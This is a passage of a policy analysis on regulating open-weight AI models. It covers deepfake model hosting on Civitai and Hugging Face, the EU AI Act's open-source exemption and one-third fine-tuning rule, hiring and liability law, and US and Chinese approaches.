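The purpose of some models is much easier to recognise. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Hugging Face and Civitai for image models that people had adapted to imitate a particular person. They found nearly 35,000, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. The models imitated people ranging from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and 96% targeted women.

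Many of the descriptions suggested that the models were meant for making sexual images of people without their consent. Civitai banned sexual images of real people but allowed models of them, and it couldn't see what users made on their own computers. A ban on every model of a real person is easier to enforce, because moderators only need to recognise whom the model depicts. But it also excludes some legitimate uses, such as satire or an actor's own digital double.

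Civitai adopted such a ban in May 2025, after its card payment processor stopped working with it. 404 Media, which had reported on the site's deepfake models for years, attributed the change to pressure from payment companies. These companies are effective because they can act within days, without a trial or a new law, and a platform that loses card payments may not survive. But they answer to neither the victims nor the users, and they may also force a platform to remove legal material simply because it could damage their own reputation.

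In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models from Civitai to Hugging Face. This is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so the ban may have made many models harder to find, although other copies could be on sites that nobody checked. Hugging Face now had the same problem, though it had not changed its own rules. In June 2026, Transformer reported that the platform hosted tools for making fake nude images of senior American politicians.

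Takedowns can reduce new downloads, but they can't remove the copies people have already made, which may number in the hundreds for a single model. They work better when platforms cooperate. If Civitai had shared digital fingerprints of the banned files, Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies automatically, much as LAION compared its images with lists of known abuse material. An uploader could still get around the block by changing the weights slightly, which would give the file a new fingerprint. Ancestry tests like those researchers have developed for language models might recognise these altered copies, but a platform would need versions that work on image models and would have to run them on every upload.

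### Nvidia and the main platform

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, but the deal hasn't closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still expect to complete it in the first half of 2027 and that regulators have yet to approve it.

The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a fundamental distribution point for AI and use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia promises to keep the platform open to models from every developer and not to require its own chips. Its competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm are among Hugging Face's investors, so they will receive some of the money from the sale.

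In *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (Deutscher, 2026), an analyst says Nvidia would also see, before the public does, which models and datasets are becoming popular. This information could help a platform notice that a dangerous model is spreading.

The purchase could improve moderation or weaken it. Nvidia has far more money than Hugging Face for testing models and reviewing complaints, and Huang lists safety and model evaluation among the areas where it can help. But Nvidia profits when people run more models, and each removal may look like a broken promise to developers who were told the platform would stay open. Huang's announcement doesn't include a plan for models with their safeguards removed. If Nvidia introduced strict rules, they would immediately cover the world's largest collection of open models, but uploaders who disagreed could move their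 files to another site.

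## What does the law require, and from whom?

Z.ai chose the two-week delay for GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face decides for itself which models to remove. Governments can make such measures mandatory, but they first have to decide whether the duty falls on whoever trained the original weights, whoever modified them or whoever uses the resulting model. The European Union has the most detailed rules on this.

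### What open models escape in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the systems people build from them. Most duties fall on the provider, whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the European market under their own name. The European Commission enforces the rules for models, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how it interprets them. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

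Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) and it can generate language or create images or video from text. If a developer uploads such a model to a hosting platform, the developer, not the platform, is its provider.

Providers of open-source models escape some of the duties:

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
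|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

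The copyright policy and the data summary are still required because, as the European Commission notes, publishing a model under an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data. In its July 2025 template for the summary, the Commission asks providers to list the websites that supplied the most text or images, but not individual works.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It must also publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information about use, including the model's abilities and limitations. It doesn't have to publish the training data or training code, so "open source" in the Act is closer to open-weight than to the Open Source Initiative's definition.

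Unlike the Open Source Initiative, the Commission accepts licences with proportionate bans on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights. But a licence doesn't qualify for the exemption if it limits use to research or, like Llama's, requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get extra permission. A developer can sell optional support alongside a free model, but loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use.

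The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that much compute. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

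Some of the extra duties fit open weights badly. Protecting weights from theft has little point after publication, and a developer can't report incidents it never hears about. Testing before release is more useful, because the developer can still decide not to publish.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model, but a recall wouldn't delete the copies on other people's computers.

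### The one-third rule

A developer who fine-tunes a general-purpose model could in principle become the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's test, this happens if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as a practical sign of such a change, so a modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

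The guidelines include a formula for estimating the compute of language models that use all their weights for every token:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For a model with 30 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on 100 million, the sums are:

- Original training: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations
- One third of that: 9 × 10^23
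- Fine-tuning: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 1.8 × 10^19

The fine-tuning is below the threshold by a factor of 50,000. To reach it, the modifier would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, a third of the amount used in the original training.

Far less training than that can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as it did when Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. In the hiring example, the fine-tuning that made the model less fair wouldn't make the software firm the provider of a new general-purpose model.

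The European Commission chose compute partly because developers can estimate it fairly easily. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, since the same fine-tuning takes more operations on a larger model. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the rule mainly forward-looking. A much lower threshold would cover many people who adapt models for harmless purposes, such as translating into Dutch. But compute measures how much processing a modification took, and removing a safeguard takes very little.

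The one-third rule is only an indicator, so the European Commission could argue that a small but dangerous modification significantly changed a model's systemic risk. It would then have to explain its own *General FAQ*, in which it assures developers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third.

Several developers can also change a model a great deal without any of them using more than a third of the original compute. If two developers in turn each use 30%, the total is 60%. Merging two models takes almost no training compute. With distillation, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count towards the smaller one's total, so a model could acquire a dangerous ability from a much larger model and stay well below 10^25.

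A modifier who can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. For the model with 30 billion weights, the lower threshold corresponds to about 185 billion tokens, still 1,850 times as many as in the example.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has fairly light duties for an ordinary model, since it only has to document its own changes and data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also takes on all the safety duties.

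### Hiring as a high-risk use

The AI Act also regulates systems according to their use, regardless of the amount of compute. It classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, and its general exclusion for open-source systems doesn't cover them. The provider of a high-risk system must examine its data for bias, test and document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to supervise the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is in use. A rejected applicant can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision.

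If the software firm sold a finished screening system, it would be the provider and the recruiter would be the deployer. A recruiter who downloads only the weights and builds a screening program around them may be both. Anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use also becomes a provider, however little they change the weights.

The Commission published draft guidelines on these classifications in May 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for the decision, even when a person makes it. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a person could be exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications itself would be high-risk.

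This gives upstream companies a reason to write "not for hiring" in their documents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, strengthens that incentive. When somebody turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally hand over documentation, explain known faults and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it clearly stated that its system should not be changed into a high-risk one. A recruiter who ignored that warning would have to meet a provider's duties without the original provider's help. The exemption may be fair to the original provider, but it doesn't make the recruiter's system safer for applicants.

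Another clause could be harder on open-weight developers. Anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical help they will give. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the clause would require a developer whose free general-purpose model ends up in a thousand hiring systems to sign an agreement with the provider of each one, including many companies it has never heard of. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine. Standard terms that users accept when they download the model might solve the problem, but people who get a copy from somebody else never see them.

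None of this protects applicants yet, because the European Union postponed the high-risk rules for hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did so mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market before these dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. For example, if a recruiter installs a lawful system in November 2027 and doesn't change it, the new duties may never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

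To test for bias by comparing selection rates, a recruiter may need to know applicants' ethnicity or religion, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The amended Act now lets both providers and deployers use such data to find and correct bias if nothing less intrusive would work, but they must delete the data afterwards and may not pass them to anyone else. The recruiter can therefore measure the bias but can't send the sensitive records to the software firm that would have to repair the model. The new permission also doesn't require deployers to test for bias.

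Ordinary discrimination law applies regardless of who built the model. European employers may not use a seemingly neutral method that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But those facts are hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired somebody else, although a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer.

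### A ban that covers open image models

The AI Act forbids a few uses of AI altogether, and on 2 December 2026 it added a ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it puts a system on the market for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them.

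The second case applies only if people can get these results "without requiring significant technical modification". A developer of an open image model therefore has to guard against users who type in a request, but probably not against skilled people who retrain the model. The European Union's list of possible safeguards includes cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, both of which affect the weights. When people get around the safeguards, the provider has to respond in ways that are reasonable for its method of release, and the regulation names open-source release as one such method.

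The difficult cases will be adapters that make an image model imitate a particular person. Loading one takes a few clicks but changes how the model behaves, and courts haven't decided whether that is a significant modification. The ban may also not cover many of the people involved. A hobbyist can deny putting anything on the market, since that means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and someone who uses AI privately at home isn't a deployer under the Act. Their victims have to rely on criminal law.

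### Compensation for injuries

The AI Act provides for fines but not for compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly fills that gap for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes either point too hard to prove, a court can presume it. The court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence.

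The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Suppose a volunteer publishes a model, and a company builds it into an app that recommends insulin doses. If a fault in the model causes the app to recommend a dangerous dose, an injured patient can claim from the company but not from the volunteer. The company therefore has a strong reason to test what it downloads. This division seems sensible, since the company earns money from the app and can buy insurance.

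The law is less clear when a large company gives weights away to attract customers for its chips or cloud services. A court would have to decide whether the release is part of a commercial activity even though the weights are free.

Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules don't set their own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen, and creates or increases a danger. A short fine-tuning run could meet that test while falling 50,000 times below the AI Act's one-third threshold. If two companies are liable for the same injury, the victim can claim the full amount from either and leave them to settle their shares.

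But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. A rejected job applicant who has lost only income can't claim under it. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, including discrimination claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

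### Stewards of open-source software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, is a possible model for how the law could treat open-source developers. It distinguishes manufacturers, who sell products, from open-source software stewards, which are organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturers. Typical stewards are the foundations behind widely used free programs.

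Stewards must adopt a security policy, handle reported flaws, cooperate with authorities and report certain attacks, but they don't face fines. Companies that put free components into their products must check those components carefully, report any flaws they find to the maintainer and share any fixes they develop. Most of these rules apply from 11 December 2027.

A steward for AI models could publish accurate model cards, list known derivatives, keep a contact address for complaints, and warn registered users about new faults. The software firm in the hiring example would have to report bias it found in the base model, so that the next developer didn't need to rediscover it. Research institutes such as Ai2 could probably do a steward's work with little change to what they do now.

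Models and their derivatives are harder to repair than ordinary software, so the comparison between the two has limits. Only organisations can be stewards, but individuals publish most of the models on Hugging Face. A steward that has no budget and can't be fined may also do little. Stewardship seems best suited to the few hundred models that many others depend on.

### The United States

American states have focused on the developers of the largest models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chae and colleagues note that California's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. The model in the worked example used about a thirty-seventh of that.

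| | EU AI Act, systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Every provider | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
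| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Exempts open weights | No | No | No |

Neither state forbids publishing a dangerous model. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators agreed to drop the ban when she signed the bill.

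The California law leaves it somewhat unclear whether a small firm that briefly fine-tunes an existing model above 10^26 operations has made a frontier model of its own. The law could be read that way because it counts the original training and any later fine-tuning together when measuring a model's compute, but it could also be read to mean that the firm didn't train the model in the relevant sense. Under either reading, the firm's revenue would be too low for the heaviest duties to apply.

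Federal policy has favoured open weights under both Biden and Trump. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to restrict them and recommended monitoring the risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged developers to publish open models. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, which could affect the laws in California and New York.

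American export controls generally don't apply to information that anyone can obtain, so they don't stop a company from publishing weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, but the rule exempted published weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

Other laws deal with particular harms. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires social media sites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't cover the models that made the images. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit before they use automated hiring tools, and to publish the selection rates for different groups. This duty falls on the employer,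 which has the applications, whether or not the underlying model is open.

### China

Chinese regulation mainly covers services offered to the public. Rules from 2023 require providers of public chatbots to prevent discrimination and illegal content, but exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore publish weights abroad without following these rules, though other Chinese laws would still apply.

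Technical standards fill in the details. A 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee lists 31 risks, including discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and health. It requires a service to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The second limit keeps developers from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. These tests measure the service as its provider runs it, so they show little about how the model behaves after someone else modifies its weights.

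China may soon control exports of models too. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The analysis site ChinaTalk reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

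If the final rules keep this approach, the government could review a powerful model before its weights leave the country, the only point at which a review could prevent the release. But the ministry aims to protect China's technology as well as prevent misuse, so it could block a safe model for commercial reasons or approve a risky one to gain influence. Either decision would affect the many developers elsewhere who build on Qwen.

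### Should open source be exempt?

EU lawmakers justified the exemption by arguing that open models help research and economic growth, and that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. Both arguments have some merit. A university that had to appoint lawyers and prepare documents for strangers might decide not to publish its model, and outsiders can test an open-weight model without permission.

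However, most hobbyists never become providers of a general-purpose model, so the exemption doesn't mainly help them. The European Commission gives the example of an image model whose training took 200,000 processor-hours, or about 10^23 operations, which would cost €200,000 at an assumed €1 an hour. Newer processors need fewer hours, but a developer who reaches that threshold has usually spent a substantial sum and could probably afford to document how it tested the model.

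Liesenfeld and Dingemanse objected to the exemption before the Act was final. They warned that if the licence decides what counts as open source, a company can release the weights, the least informative part of its system, under an open licence and avoid explaining the rest. They compared this to fair trade coffee, which began as a movement to help farmers but was weakened, they argued, when multinational companies lobbied for looser standards. They also predicted intense lobbying over how detailed the training-data summary would have to be.

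The final Act addresses part of this objection. Developers must publish the summary and describe their models' limitations, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. For other models, the exemption still removes the duty to give downstream companies the fuller documentation they need to build on the model, including details of its training data. A recruiter who becomes the provider of a high-risk system must examine data and document tests, possibly using a base model whose developer was exempt from keeping comparable records.

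A better exemption would depend on what the developer discloses. A developer that publishes its data, training code and test results could be exempt from further paperwork, because anyone can already read what an authority would ask for. One that publishes only weights would have to supply the missing documents, perhaps in a shorter form if it is a university or a small non-profit. Regulators would have to look beyond the licence, which takes time, but Liesenfeld and Dingemanse have shown that a small team can score dozens of models this way.

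The case for exempting open models from safety testing is weaker than the case for exempting them from paperwork, because an open release can't be undone. The EU and both American states have accepted this for the largest models. For models below their compute thresholds, they rely on developers' own judgement, except where the European Commission designates a model.

### People and places out of reach

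European rules apply to a developer anywhere in the world that puts a model on the EU market, but enforcing them abroad is difficult. EU authorities have leverage over a foreign company with European customers or offices. A company that only publishes free weights may have neither, and if it qualifies for the open-source exemption, it doesn't need a representative in the EU whom the authorities could contact.

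A foreign developer can also clearly and unequivocally exclude the EU from its release. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company then has to answer for the model, even though it may be a small firm that didn't train it and can't describe the training data.

The authorities may have no one to fine when a model is modified anonymously. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result under an invented name is probably not acting commercially, uses too little compute to become a provider, and may live in a country with no such law. Police can pursue people for crimes they commit with the model, if they can identify them. Requiring all uploaders to prove their identity would make identification easier, but it would also expose researchers and dissidents who have good reasons for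 anonymity, and uploaders could move to sites without the requirement.

Authorities can more easily reach companies with a known address. European law already requires hosting platforms to let people report illegal content and to handle those reports, and some banned image generators might count as such content. Cloud companies, payment firms and employers are also identifiable. If a regulator can't find the person who modified a hiring model, it can still inspect the recruiter using it, order the recruiter to stop using it and impose a fine. This works against companies that make decisions about the public, but not against a criminal running a model at home.
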